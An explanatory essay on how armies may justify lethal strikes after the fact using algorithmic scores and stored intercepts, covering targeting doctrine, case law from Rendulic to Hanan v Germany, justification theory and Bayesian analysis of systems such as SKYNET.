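# Justifying lethal decisions after the fact with algorithmic outputs and intercepted evidence

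## What it means to justify a killing after the fact

In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported, citing sources in Israel's signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, that Israeli authorities had used stored phone calls of Palestinians in the West Bank to "justify their killing after the fact". Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025) quotes that phrase from the investigation. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* paraphrases its sources for the claim about killings and cites no particular case. The officer it quotes about finding "the excuse" is talking about arrests. The army replied that it complies with international law. The outlets say the calls were stored on Microsoft's servers, and Microsoft has said that its own review supports "elements" of the reporting.

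An after-the-fact justification is a reason that someone gives for a lethal decision after carrying it out, whether or not anyone acted on that reason at the time. Armed forces and security services give such reasons to reporters, relatives, courts and their own superiors, and a reason given late may well be true and complete. But a service that records calls in bulk and runs software that scores people can also search its stored data after a death for material that would support the killing. This retrospective search may turn up a good deal about the person who died, but what it reveals about the decision depends on the evidence at the time, which is what the decision-makers knew, or could reasonably have found out, before they decided. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* contains a version of this standard. It requires a commander who has to judge whether a building with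 both civilian and military uses is a lawful target to do so in good faith, on the information available at the time.

### From nomination to damage assessment

Armies describe the targeting process in different ways, but the main steps are much the same. NATO and the United States each use a six-phase cycle. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, condense the cycle to four phases: setting goals, identifying targets, executing the mission and assessing the result. In practice the phases overlap, and staff often go back a step.

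The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) describes the paperwork in detail. The process begins with a target nomination, the proposal of a person or place for attack. Analysts then open an electronic target folder for intelligence, planning and legal information. The commander may ask intelligence agencies to vet the proposal, which the Joint Chiefs recommend only where the risk of mischaracterising the target is high. The agencies' answers clarify the uncertainty but do not bind the commander. Next, a board or similar body validates the target by checking it against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when troops may use force. NATO also checks the accuracy and credibility of the sources behind the target. Planners match validated targets with weapons and estimate the likely harm to civilians, and the commander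 approves a ranked list. Where civilians may die, the Joint Chiefs forbid staff to decide solely by a "mechanistic or numeric process".

For targets that turn up in the middle of an operation, US forces use a faster sequence with the steps find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. To fix a target is to establish what and where it is, and the target step is when staff decide whether to attack. Before attacking they need positive identification, which NATO defines as reasonable certainty that the thing or person is a valid military objective. This covers function as well as location, so knowing exactly where a man is standing is not enough. If a single aircraft can both detect and attack the target, coordination and approval may be very brief.

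After a strike, staff carry out a battle damage assessment to establish whether the weapon hit and what it did. NATO also wants a mechanism for tracking civilian casualties at this stage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff list four products of the final phase: the damage assessment, assessments of how well the munitions worked and of collateral damage, and a recommendation on whether to attack again. None of these is a review of whether the target belonged on the list. Staff can complete the cycle without revisiting the reasons for the nomination, which may never be reviewed unless someone opens a separate inquiry.

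### Where software and intercepts come in

A decision-support system is software that gathers data and suggests or ranks options, such as targets, for a human to accept or reject. An algorithmic output is whatever the system produces, such as a score, label, match, ranking or generated text. Blanchard and Bruun identify uses for these systems at most stages of the targeting cycle. At nomination, software can compare people's habits with those of existing suspects and propose people who resemble them. In planning, it can help choose a munition or estimate civilian harm. During the mission, it can track a phone and alert an operator when the owner reaches a given place. Afterwards, it can contribute to damage assessments and after-action reports. An army may therefore use software both to propose a target and to help write up the attack. Some platforms combine most of these steps on one screen.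 The US military's Maven Smart System does so, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS.

Intercepts, the communications that an intelligence service captures, can enter at the same points. A recorded call may be the only reason for a nomination. A phone signal may locate the person carrying the phone. After the strike, analysts may hear others discuss who died or return to old recordings. For every recording, it matters both when it was captured and when somebody first listened to it or read a transcript. A press statement can cite "intelligence" without disclosing either date.

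Blanchard and Bruun point out that a false identification by a decision-support system does harm only if a human accepts it as true and acts on it, whereas an autonomous weapon can attack on a false identification directly. So "the system flagged him" is an incomplete account of any killing that involved a decision-support system, because it leaves out the person who decided that the flag was enough reason to kill.

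That person may have been subject to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. Blanchard and Bruun use researcher Ingvild Bode's slightly different definition, which compares people's trust in the machine with their trust in their own critical thinking. Accuracy is the better standard for judging a decision. An officer who agrees with a system 99 times in 100 may be behaving sensibly if the system is right that often and he has no better information, but the same rate of agreement is a warning sign if the system is right 80 times in 100.

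To find out what information the officer had, an investigator needs the strike record, which is the logs, video, messages, approvals and assessments that document an attack. The target folder is an obvious place to start, but analysts keep adding to it after the strike, so the investigator has to know which entries were there beforehand.

### Three different acts

Suppose a spokesperson announces, two days after a strike, that the dead man was a weapons courier. She may be reporting the officers' reason for the strike, that they believed intelligence identifying him as a courier. She may be adding confirmation, because the officers already believed he was a courier and papers since found in his house support that. Or she may be supplying a reason that nobody had at the time, because the officers struck him for something else, or by mistake, and only a later search revealed that he carried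 weapons. The public hears the same statement in all three cases, and it may be true in each.

These justifications are very different as accounts of the decision. If the spokesperson is reporting the officers' actual reason, records from before the strike can support or refute her claim. Confirmation found later can show that the officers were right about the man, but not that they had good grounds, since people are sometimes right on poor grounds. Whether their grounds were good depends only on the original intelligence. A reason that nobody had at the time does not explain why the man was killed. It may still be relevant, for example to an inquiry into whether he was a civilian, but it is misleading to present it as the reason for the strike.

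Evidence found after a killing can partly confirm the original reason and partly supply a new one. The officers may have had only a vague suspicion, such as that the man often visited a house fighters used, and a later search may produce something much graver and more specific, such as a plan for an attack. The new evidence loosely supports the suspicion but also tends to replace it in the army's public account. A fair statement would include both the original suspicion and the later evidence, with their dates.

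### Justification and excuse

Lawyers and philosophers distinguish a justification from an excuse. Justifying a killing means claiming that it was right, or at least permissible. Excusing it means conceding that it was wrong but claiming that the person who did it is not to blame, for instance because an algorithm gave him a wrong answer. In ordinary speech, people use "justify" for both, which makes it easy to shift from one claim to the other.

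An army can use an algorithmic output to defend a strike whether or not the dead man was a fighter. If he was, a high score helps the army argue that it had good reason to strike, and if he was a baker, the army can say that the same score misled the officer. Using the score both ways is not improper in itself, because a score that gave good grounds before the strike did so whoever the man turned out to be. But both defences require the grounds to have been good, so they raise much the same questions about how reliable the officer had reason to think the system was, what other evidence he had, and what he could have checked in the time available.

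An excuse also covers only the person who has it. Saying "the system was wrong" may excuse an officer who reasonably trusted it, but it leaves out the people who tested the system, chose the threshold for a "high" score or told him to approve its suggestions within seconds, who may also be to blame.

Philosophers disagree about whether a fact that nobody knew at the time can make a killing right. Even if it can, that fact cannot have been anyone's reason for the killing.

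### An invented example

- **09:00.** A decision-support system gives a man a score of 87 out of 100 for membership of an armed group.
- **09:02.** An officer with the authority to do so approves a strike.
- **09:10.** A missile kills the man at a roadside.
- **11:30 the next day.** An analyst searches stored calls and finds one, recorded six days before the strike, in which the man appears to arrange a delivery of rifles.

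If nobody has altered the 09:00 log entry, an investigator can use it to establish that the output existed before the approval and that the officer could have relied on it, but not that he did. She also cannot read the 87 as an 87 per cent chance that the man was a member unless testing has shown that the system's scores correspond to actual probabilities. She would also want the software version and input data, since running the system again a week later might produce a different number.

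The approval at 09:02 shows who made the decision and when, and that the officer spent at most two minutes on this output. He may already have been following the man for months, or he may never have heard the name before. The timestamps can't settle which, but earlier messages, older entries in the folder or a log of what he opened on his screen might. If the record is complete and contains none of these, those two minutes appear to have been the whole review. Even then, one quick approval would not establish automation bias, because it takes a series of decisions to demonstrate a tendency.

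After the strike at 09:10, no new information could have changed the outcome. In the eight minutes between the approval and the strike, someone could still have called off the attack, and under Joint Chiefs of Staff doctrine, identification continues through the engagement in case the situation changes. Video from those minutes therefore counts as evidence available at the time. If a child walked up to the man at 09:06, the investigator has to ask who was watching. The hit proves that the missile reached the roadside, but it does not establish who the man was.

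If the recording of the call is genuine, the voice is his and the translation is accurate, it is evidence that he dealt in weapons. It is also one case in which a high score coincided with real involvement, which is a little evidence about the system. But nobody had listened to the call by 09:02, so it cannot have influenced the officer's decision and cannot show that the officer took care.

Suppose the analyst had instead found a recording in which the man complains that the armed group is extorting money from his bakery. Everything the officer saw and did between 09:00 and 09:10 would be the same. If the decision was careless in that case, it was also careless when the recording was about rifles, because the two cases differ only in the officer's luck.

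However, the call had been in the archive for six days. If a search took one minute, the officer could reasonably have run it before he approved the strike, so the call counts as evidence available to him at the time. It was still not his reason for approving the strike, because he skipped the search. Any recordings that pointed the other way were just as easy to find, so the investigator should ask for the search terms and everything the next day's search returned, not only the call that the army wants to play.

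An honest statement on the second day would be that an officer approved the strike based on a score, and that a call found since then suggests the man dealt in rifles. "We struck him because he was arranging a delivery of rifles" may describe the man accurately, but it gives a false account of why the officer approved the strike.

### What outsiders have to go on

Few real cases come with a log as tidy as this one. Law and moral theory address what a decision-maker must answer for, and probability theory addresses how much a score or a later match can prove. Researchers have tested experimentally whether AI models' explanations match how the models reached their outputs. They have also tested how people behave when they take a machine's advice or judge a decision whose outcome they already know. For particular killings, there are official inquiries, insiders' accounts, intercepts published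 by governments, and the logs and audits on which any check depends. An audit is a check of decisions or systems against their records by someone other than the people who made the decisions.

Anyone can read the theory and the experiments, but an outsider can learn from them only what to expect in general. Most of the evidence that would settle a particular case is in the strike record. Armed forces keep most of these records secret, and the party that decides what to release is usually the one defending itself. In the invented case, the public would probably hear the call about the rifles but would be much less likely to learn about the two minutes.

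## Legal and moral theory: judging a decision by what was known at the time

Under the laws of war, courts judge an attack by the information reasonably available at the time to the people who decided on it. The best-known early use of this rule protected a general whose fears turned out to be mistaken, but it also works against a commander who was careless and happened to be right.

### The Rendulic rule

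In late 1944, General Lothar Rendulic withdrew a German army from Finland into Finnmark, the northernmost province of Norway. His troops removed the inhabitants and then destroyed housing, bridges, roads, ports and communication lines. The Russians never followed in the strength he had expected. After the war, prosecutors charged him with wanton destruction before the United States Military Tribunal at Nuremberg in *In re List and Others* (1948), a trial of ten senior German officers usually called the Hostages Trial.

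The judges conceded that, in retrospect, the evidence could well support the conclusion that the destruction had not been militarily necessary. They acquitted Rendulic on this charge because they considered themselves "obliged to judge the situation as it appeared to the defendant at the time". According to the extracts in the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Hostages Trial* (1949), he knew that very good Russian troops were pursuing him, with two or three land routes open to them and ships available for a landing behind his lines. Germany had recalled his four best mountain divisions, about half his strength, and the cold and the short days made air reconnaissance almost impossible. The judges had more than his word that he had feared an attack, since the gun emplacements and foxholes his army had prepared for one were still visible in Finnmark.

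Whether the tribunal applied its own rule well is disputed. *The Inclusion of Finnmark's Devastation and Forced Evacuation Charge in Hostage*, a chapter in *Honest Errors?*, a book on the case's legacy, argues that the judges did not consider all the available information. It also points out that the International Military Tribunal had convicted Rendulic's superior, Alfred Jodl, on the same facts 500 days earlier. If that criticism is right, the acquittal shows how much the rule depends on the court having a full record of what the defendant knew.

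The charge also concerned property, and the tribunal found no evidence that the evacuation had directly cost any lives. Lawyers now apply the rule to killings, for which its wording is lenient. The tribunal asked whether Rendulic had acted "within the limits of honest judgment", and a commander can judge honestly without having checked the facts.

Other parts of the same judgment close some of that gap. Several defendants claimed they had not known what units in their territory were doing. The tribunal replied that a commanding general must require adequate reports and ask for more when they are incomplete. If he fails to, he is "in no position to plead his own dereliction as a defence". The tribunal applied this to Wilhelm List. His headquarters had received reports that thousands of people had been killed in reprisals, and he had never condemned the killings or called anyone to account.

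The judges in List were discussing generals who governed occupied territory, and they treated officers with a purely tactical command differently in some respects. Applying List's standard to an officer who approves a single strike therefore requires further argument. That officer's duty to seek information comes from a later treaty.

### Doubt and verification in Additional Protocol I

Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions, contains two rules on identifying targets. Article 50(1) treats anyone whose status is in doubt as a civilian. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not one. Israel and the United States have not ratified the Protocol, but both accept that customary law requires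 feasible precautions.

The definition of "feasible" matters here, and several states attached declarations explaining how they read the Protocol. The ICRC's *Ratification of the Additional Protocols by the United Kingdom* (1998) reproduces the British ones. The United Kingdom takes "feasible" to mean practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. It adds that commanders must base their decisions on the information from all sources that is "reasonably available to them" when they decide.

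Australia made almost the same declaration without the word "reasonably". The difference matters once an army keeps a large archive. Information that an officer could find in a minute is reasonably available to him even if he has never seen it, but a recording in an untranslated backlog of a million calls probably isn't. Algeria's declaration, which the WIPO page on the *Protocol additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* reproduces, treats both the information and the means available at the time as decisive, so it fits a commander who has the recording but no translator.

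The British also narrowed article 50(1), which presumes that a person is a civilian "in case of doubt". In their view, the presumption applies only where "substantial doubt" remains after the commander has assessed the available information, and it does not override his duty to protect his troops. Suppose a system gives a man a high score, but testing has shown that about one in eight people with that score are civilians. That seems enough to raise a doubt under the treaty's wording. An officer relying on the British reading could dispute whether that doubt is substantial, though it is hard to see how he could do so without first assessing the available information.

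Learning who a strike killed does not change how well the officer verified the target beforehand. An officer might watch a man for weeks, check two independent sources and find nothing to contradict them, then learn that the missile killed a baker who resembled a fighter. That discovery does not make his verification inadequate. Another officer might approve a strike on a rumour when he had time to check it. Even if the dead man turns out to have been a fighter, the officer still failed to verify the target.

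The officer breached Article 57's duty to check by not running a search that was available before the strike, even if that search would have confirmed the target's status. The result of a later search still matters to an investigator working out what the breach caused, because an officer who had run the search beforehand might have approved the same strike.

### The reasonably well-informed person

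Rendulic's judges concentrated on whether his belief was honest. A trial chamber of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) used a more demanding test in *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), the case against the former commander of the Bosnian Serb corps that besieged Sarajevo. An attack was proportionate if the expected civilian harm was not excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. To decide this, the judges examined what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances could have expected, "making reasonable use of the information available to him or her".

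This standard takes the attacker's circumstances into account, so it does not require perfect knowledge. But it does require reasonable use of the available information, so an officer who reads only half the file fails it even if he sincerely believes what he read.

*The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), the ICTY's digest of the case, notes that the proportionality rule weighs "expected" damage against "anticipated" advantage, rather than the actual damage and the advantage achieved. It also cites Germany's declaration that decisions must not be judged "on the basis of hindsight". Half the victims of one shelling were soldiers, which could have helped Galić if the attack were judged in hindsight. The chamber still found the attack disproportionate, because when it was planned the attackers could clearly expect excessive harm to civilians.

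That reasoning applies to a common kind of after-the-fact justification. An army kills several bystanders while attacking someone it takes for a junior fighter, and a week later announces that he was a brigade commander. Even if he was, nobody anticipated the advantage of killing a commander, so it cannot be weighed against the bystanders' deaths. The army has to justify those deaths by the advantage it expected from killing a junior fighter.

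The chamber listed clothing, activity, age and sex among the factors that may be relevant to whether someone may be attacked. It held that nobody may attack a person when it is not reasonable to believe, given the circumstances and the information available, that the person is a combatant. Convicting someone is harder than showing that he should not have attacked. The prosecution must prove that a reasonable person could not have believed the victim was a combatant, and that the accused acted wilfully, which includes recklessness but excludes mere negligence.

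A merely negligent officer can therefore breach the duty to verify without committing this crime. An army's announcement that prosecutors have found no criminal offence leaves open whether the officer did everything feasible to verify the target. Readers of a press release can easily mistake it for a finding that the officer met that duty, and armies have an obvious interest in that mistake.

### Gotovina and the 200 metres

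Judges may still use what happened in an attack as evidence of what the attackers intended. The ICTY's case against the Croatian general Ante Gotovina depended on how much they can infer from such evidence. In August 1995 his artillery shelled Knin and three other towns during Operation Storm, the campaign in which Croatia recaptured the Serb-held Krajina region. Prosecutors alleged that the gunners had treated whole towns as targets.

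In 2011 the trial chamber compared where shells had landed with the positions of known military targets. It treated impacts within 200 metres of a target as shots at that target, and impacts farther away as evidence of unlawful shelling. The judges convicted Gotovina and sentenced him to 24 years in prison based on this analysis and other evidence, including his order to put the towns under artillery fire.

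The appeals chamber unanimously rejected the 200-metre standard in 2012. The trial judges had heard evidence that wind, temperature and other conditions affect where a shell lands, but had made no findings on those factors and had not explained how they arrived at the figure. The appeals chamber then acquitted Gotovina by three votes to two. The majority thought that without the standard, the distant impacts could not prove that anyone had aimed at civilians, particularly since the gunners might have fired at moving targets that the trial chamber had not mapped. The two dissenting judges considered the remaining evidence strong enough to uphold the conviction.

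Impact data remained relevant after the appeal. How to interpret a shell that lands 500 metres from the nearest target depends on whether the gun is normally accurate to 50 metres or often misses by 400. Similarly, an army that cites a later match as proof that its officers chose well needs to know how often the decision-support system and its users err. Critics who cite dead civilians as proof that the officers chose badly need the same information. An error figure that nobody can derive is weak evidence for the army, as it was for the prosecution.

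### Dadson and the unknowing justification

Suppose an officer orders a strike for a bad reason but, by chance, a good reason also existed. English lawyers have argued about a similar problem since *R v Dadson* (1850), which J. C. Smith describes in his lectures *Justification and Excuse in the Criminal Law*. Dadson, a constable, was guarding a copse with a loaded gun after people had been stealing wood from it. A thief came out carrying some wood and ran when Dadson called to him to stop. Dadson could not stop him any other way, so he shot him in the leg.

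The judges assumed that a constable could lawfully shoot an escaping felon to arrest him. Stealing growing wood was a felony only if the thief had two earlier convictions for it. The thief Dadson shot had several, but Dadson did not know that. The trial judge told the jury that a felony Dadson did not know about could not justify the shot. The jury convicted Dadson, and the judges who reviewed the case agreed.

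The legal scholar Glanville Williams thought the decision was wrong. He argued that it would make a British soldier guilty of murder for killing an enemy in action if the soldier believed he was killing his own drill sergeant, which Williams considered preposterous. Smith agreed about the soldier but not about Dadson. English law defined murder as killing someone under the Queen's peace, which does not cover an enemy soldier making war on the Queen, so an element of the crime is missing. Dadson had done everything the definition of his offence required, so he needed a defence. Smith thought logic did not settle whether a defence should cover someone unaware of the facts behind it, and he treated this as a question of policy. He defended the court's choice because whether the justifying facts exist is "a matter of pure chance", and their existence does not make the shooter's conduct any better.

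Parliament later gave Williams's view some support by allowing people to arrest anyone who was in fact committing certain offences, even without grounds for suspicion. Smith replied that this covers only the arrest, and that a person who uses force must show at least that he meant to make an arrest.

### Deeds, reasons and evidence

In the 1970s, the American legal theorists Paul Robinson and George Fletcher made the puzzle a general dispute. The book chapter *Testing Competing Theories* calls the two positions the deeds theory and the reasons theory. Under the deeds theory, conduct is justified if it avoids a greater harm, so that people would be happy to see it repeated in similar circumstances. Under the reasons theory, a person has a justification defence if they act for the right reason, usually to avoid a greater harm.

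Robinson (1996), in *Competing Theories of Justification*, defends the deeds theory partly because he thinks it makes the law's rules of conduct clearer to the public. If shooting escaping felons is permitted, the law should state that without referring to the shooter's state of mind. Robinson would not let Dadson go free, because a person who does the right thing while believing it is wrong can still be guilty of an attempt. Fletcher replied that a justification is an exception to a general prohibition, and should be available only when the facts support it and the person knows those facts.

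They also disagree with many other lawyers about honest mistakes. On Robinson's view, someone who reasonably but wrongly believes he is justified has only an excuse. *Will the Real Paul Robinson Please Stand Up?*, a critical essay on his work, connects this to his claim that bystanders should assist only people who really are justified. Smith thought the distinction could produce outrageous results. If police shoot a man they have mistaken for a dangerous criminal, a passer-by who helps them in the same belief should not, in his view, be liable just because the police had only an excuse.

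The philosopher Derek Parfit's *On What Matters* (2011) distinguishes three senses in which an act can be wrong. An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense if it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if we knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense if it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if we believed what the available evidence gives us decisive reason to believe, and those beliefs were true. The belief-relative sense depends on what the person actually believed. Rendulic's "honest judgment" is close to the belief-relative sense, while the test in Galić is much closer to the evidence-relative sense.

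Here is how these views treat three strikes. In the second and third, no information available before the strike gave good reason to think the man was a fighter.

| View | A careful strike kills a baker | A strike on a rumour kills a fighter | A strike out of personal revenge kills a fighter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robinson: the facts justify | Not justified, but excused | Justified | Justified, though possibly an attempted crime |
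| Fletcher: the actor must also know the facts | Not justified, but excused | Depends on whether a lucky true belief counts as knowledge | Not justified |
| Parfit, fact-relative | Wrong | Not wrong | Not wrong |
| Parfit, evidence-relative | Not wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

The middle strike matters most for algorithmic outputs. It differs slightly from Dadson's case, because Dadson had no belief about the thief's convictions, while an officer who trusts a poor score believes that the man is a fighter and is sometimes right. The man who killed for revenge would fail a requirement to have had the right reason in mind, but this officer might meet it. Only a requirement to have had good grounds would exclude both.

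The law of war partly supports each side of the dispute. The crime in Galić requires civilian victims, so an officer who kills a fighter by luck has not committed it, much as Williams's soldier has not committed murder. A prosecutor might charge an attempt if she can prove intent and the court's statute allows it. But the duty to verify concerns what the officer did beforehand. An army that proves the dead man was a fighter may therefore have a complete defence to the accusation of attacking civilians but no defence to the accusation of failing to verify the target.

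Philosophers of criminal law still disagree about whether an act is justified only if it was done for the right reason. John Gardner's *Justifications and Reasons* distinguishes an "objective" view, which requires only that sufficient legally recognised reasons for the act existed, from a "subjective" view, which requires that the person acted for sufficient reasons. Edwards (2023), in *Justification and Motivation*, examines the claim that an act is justified if and only if the person does it for the right reasons. He considers Andrew Simester's objections to Gardner's version of this claim and argues that some of them also apply to Simester's own version. Robinson's theory is the most favourable to an army that finds its reason after a strike, but even if that reason justifies the strike, it does not make the army's statement true.

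### The duty to investigate

All of these tests need someone to establish what the decision-makers knew. In *McCann and Others v United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights held that the right to life requires some form of effective official investigation when agents of the state kill people. In that case, British soldiers had shot and killed three members of the IRA, an Irish republican armed group, in Gibraltar in 1988. The soldiers had been told at their briefing that the three had a car bomb in place and could detonate it by remote control. In fact, the suspects were unarmed, had no detonator, and had left no bomb in the car.

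The court accepted that the soldiers honestly believed, with good reason, what they had been told, and it found no violation in their decision to fire. But it found, by ten votes to nine, a violation in the planning and control of the operation. The authorities had let the suspects enter Gibraltar when they could have stopped them, and had not allowed enough for the possibility that their intelligence was wrong. They had passed working hypotheses to the soldiers as near-certainties. The same thing can happen when a system presents an uncertain estimate to an officer as a label.

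Two days after the killings, police found a large quantity of explosives in a car in Marbella, Spain, which confirmed that the three had been preparing an attack. The court still found a violation in the state's planning of the operation, but the discovery did affect the remedy. The court refused to award damages to the relatives on the ground that the dead had intended to plant a bomb in Gibraltar.

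In 2006, in HCJ 769/02, *Public Committee Against Torture in Israel v Government of Israel*, Israel's Supreme Court declined to rule that targeted killings are always lawful or always unlawful. The army must have well-founded information before it classifies a civilian as taking a direct part in hostilities, and it carries a heavy burden of proof. It must not kill a person it could arrest or otherwise stop by less harmful means, and the expected harm to others must be proportionate. The court also required a thorough and independent investigation after each attack, including how precisely the target was identified.

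That last requirement covers the reasons for targeting a particular person, which a battle damage assessment leaves out. An investigation under the Israeli judgment must examine those reasons, so an army could not satisfy the requirement by searching afterward for incriminating evidence.

The court in Strasbourg returned to the subject in *Hanan v Germany* (2021). On the night of 4 September 2009, two fuel tankers that the Taliban had stolen were stuck on a sandbank in the Kunduz River in Afghanistan, and the German colonel Georg Klein ordered American aircraft to bomb them. He relied on infrared video and on an informant who repeatedly said, through an intermediary, that only insurgents were there. The strike killed dozens of people, many of them civilians, including two young sons of the applicant, Abdul Hanan. The exact toll remains disputed.

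Germany's federal prosecutor closed the criminal investigation in 2010 after concluding that Klein had been convinced no civilians were present. Hanan complained that the investigation was ineffective, but the Grand Chamber unanimously disagreed. It gave weight to the evidence the prosecutor relied on besides the colonel's later account, namely the radio traffic between the command post and the pilots and the infrared footage. Investigators had secured this evidence at once, and nobody could have altered it afterwards.

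The judgment concerned the investigation, so it did not decide whether the bombing was lawful. Critics of the strike have pointed out that Klein turned down the pilots' suggestion of a low pass over the sandbank as a show of force. The pass might have scattered the crowd or revealed more about it. Recordings from the night can establish that Klein believed the informant, but the prosecutor's finding about his belief does not settle whether it was reasonable to rely on the informant alone.

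### Whether an algorithmic output can count as verification

A commander who cites a system's output is usually claiming to have done what was feasible. Some military lawyers argue that this claim can succeed. They read article 57 as requiring an analysis but not requiring a human to perform it, so software may one day do the job as well as a person or better. They made this argument about weapons with autonomous functions, but it applies at least as strongly to a system whose output a human still has to approve. If a well-tested system identifies fighters more accurately than tired analysts do, a commander who ignored it would have trouble showing that he had done everything feasible.

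In *Proportionality under Pressure*, a policy note for the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain, Dorsey (2025) accepts that algorithmic systems can sometimes help protect civilians. But she warns of decisions that are "algorithmically justified" and still break the law. She judges decisions by the standard of the reasonable military commander, which is what a trained and competent commander would decide under similar conditions. She also warns of automation bias, and fears that an early casualty estimate will anchor commanders' judgement even when new information contradicts it. A system can also generate so many targets so quickly that staff skip verification.

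Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, examine the concern using Israel's reported use of such systems since October 2023. They argue that the software's role in identifying, selecting and nominating targets could constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions, and they reject the assumption that it merely assists people.

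Dorsey's objection is strongest for proportionality, where a commander has to weigh lives against military advantage and no measurement can determine the answer. A system could in principle be good at judging whether a man belongs to an armed group, because that is a question of fact. Dorsey cites two other legal writers, Wen Zhou and Anna Rosalie Greipl, who think a system can provide valuable input on whether a person is a lawful target but should never replace human judgement.

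Whether an officer can reasonably rely on an algorithmic output depends largely on what it is supposed to verify. If a system nominates a man because of his phone contacts, an officer who then consults the same score learns nothing new. A second system adds little if it draws on the same contacts. Video of the man carrying a weapon, or a source whose information did not feed into the original score, could be a real check. If someone is about to fire on a patrol and a reliable automatic detection is the only information available, relying on it may be all that is feasible. The same reliance would be much harder to justify if the man were asleep at home and the army had been tracking him for a month.

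An army's defence that its officers had only seconds for each target is weaker if the army itself chose to generate more targets than its staff could check. The British definition of "feasible" takes account of military considerations, so the need for speed can count in the army's favour when the enemy forces it to act quickly. But article 57 covers people who plan attacks as well as those who approve them, and McCann, although a case about policing in peacetime, shows that a court can clear the people who fired and still find fault with those who planned the operation.

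The officer also needs some basis for trusting the output before he uses it. A validation study completed a year later may show that the system was accurate all along, but he could not have relied on the study that night.

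## Probability theory: what a score or a later match can prove

To judge whether an officer had good reason to trust a score, an investigator needs to know how often people with that score belong to the armed group. Tests of the software are not enough to establish this, because it also depends on how rare members are among the people scored, which an army often does not know.

### How data becomes a label

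A classifier is software that learns from examples to sort new cases into groups. Analysts who want to find members of an armed group start with some people they believe are members and others they assume are not. They describe each person with a list of numbers, such as how often he changed SIM cards last month or how many nights he spent away from home. The software finds combinations of these numbers that separate the two sets, then scores everyone else by how closely they resemble the suspected members.

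Somebody then chooses a threshold, and everyone who scores above it gets a label. With the threshold at 80, the man in the invented example, who scored 87, is labelled a "suspected member", and a man who scored 79 is not. Lowering the threshold to 75 would catch some members the system had missed, but it would also flag more innocent people. The miss rate is the share of real members who score below the threshold, and the false alarm rate is the share of non-members who score above it.

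An officer needs to know the chance that a man the system has flagged is innocent. The 10 per cent "error rate" that insiders reported for the Israeli system Lavender could mean that one in ten flagged people is innocent, or that the system flags one in ten innocent people. In a population of a million with few members of an armed group, the second error rate would put nearly 100,000 innocent people on the list.

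### Bayes' rule and rare targets

Bayes' rule gives the officer's figure. In its odds form it is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds, before the new evidence, that the man is a member, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of that evidence if he is a member divided by its probability if he is not. Odds of 1 to 9 are the same as a probability of 10 per cent.

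Suppose a system flags half of all members and 1 per cent of everyone else, which gives a likelihood ratio of 50. If other intelligence had already put the man's chance of membership at 10 per cent, the flag raises the odds from 1:9 to 50:9, a probability of about 85 per cent. If the army runs the same system, with the same error rates, over a whole city where one resident in a thousand is a member, a flag raises the odds from 1:999 to 50:999, a probability of just under 5 per cent.

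People, including trained professionals, tend to overlook the prior odds. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the example of a mammogram that detects 80 per cent of breast cancers and correctly clears 90 per cent of healthy women. When 1 per cent of the women screened have cancer, only about 7 per cent of those who test positive have it, but physicians often mistake the 80 per cent detection rate for that figure.

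Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, calculates how strong a flag must be when targets are rare. If 1 per cent of people are targets, the likelihood ratio must be at least 99 for a flag to be right half the time, and 891 for it to be right nine times in ten. Pollanen studies the software that American courts use to predict whether defendants will commit violence before trial, and estimates its likelihood ratios at only about 2 to 6. The same algebra applies to any yes-or-no judgement about a rare property, including one that an experienced analyst makes without software.

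If an army recalibrated a misleading score, so that an 87 became, say, "12 per cent", the display would be more accurate and an officer might be less likely to read too much into it, but the evidence would be no stronger. Pollanen proves that if recalibration keeps people in the same order, the same people are above the corresponding threshold as before, so the likelihood ratio there stays the same.

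### SKYNET

SKYNET, a US National Security Agency (NSA) program that scored phone records in Pakistan, is one of the few military or intelligence systems with public test figures. The figures are old, and the analysts called their results preliminary. They come from June 2012 slides that the whistleblower Edward Snowden leaked and that The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces.

The analysts were looking for couriers who served al-Qaeda's senior leaders. They had seven pairs of phone and SIM numbers they attributed to known couriers, and described each phone's behaviour with 80 features. Their best classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. To test it, they held back one courier pair at a time, trained the software to tell the other six from random Pakistani phones, and checked whether it could find the pair they had held back. With the threshold set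 to miss half the couriers, the false alarm rate was 0.18 per cent. It fell to 0.008 per cent after they added training examples from intelligence reports containing the word "courier".

The usual calculation multiplies these rates by 55 million. Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) arrives at about 99,000 mislabelled people from the higher rate, and the lower one gives 4,400. The arithmetic is right, but the 55 million were "selectors", meaning phone identifiers, and one person can have several. The analysts also measured the false alarm rates on a sample of 100,000 selectors, as the table in the copy hosted by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) shows. In that sample, 0.008 per cent is eight selectors, so a few more or fewer would change the estimate substantially. The analysts ran their classifiers on all 55 million selectors, but the slides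 contain no list of 4,400 suspects. That number is an estimate of how many selectors the NSA would have wrongly flagged had it applied this threshold to all of them.

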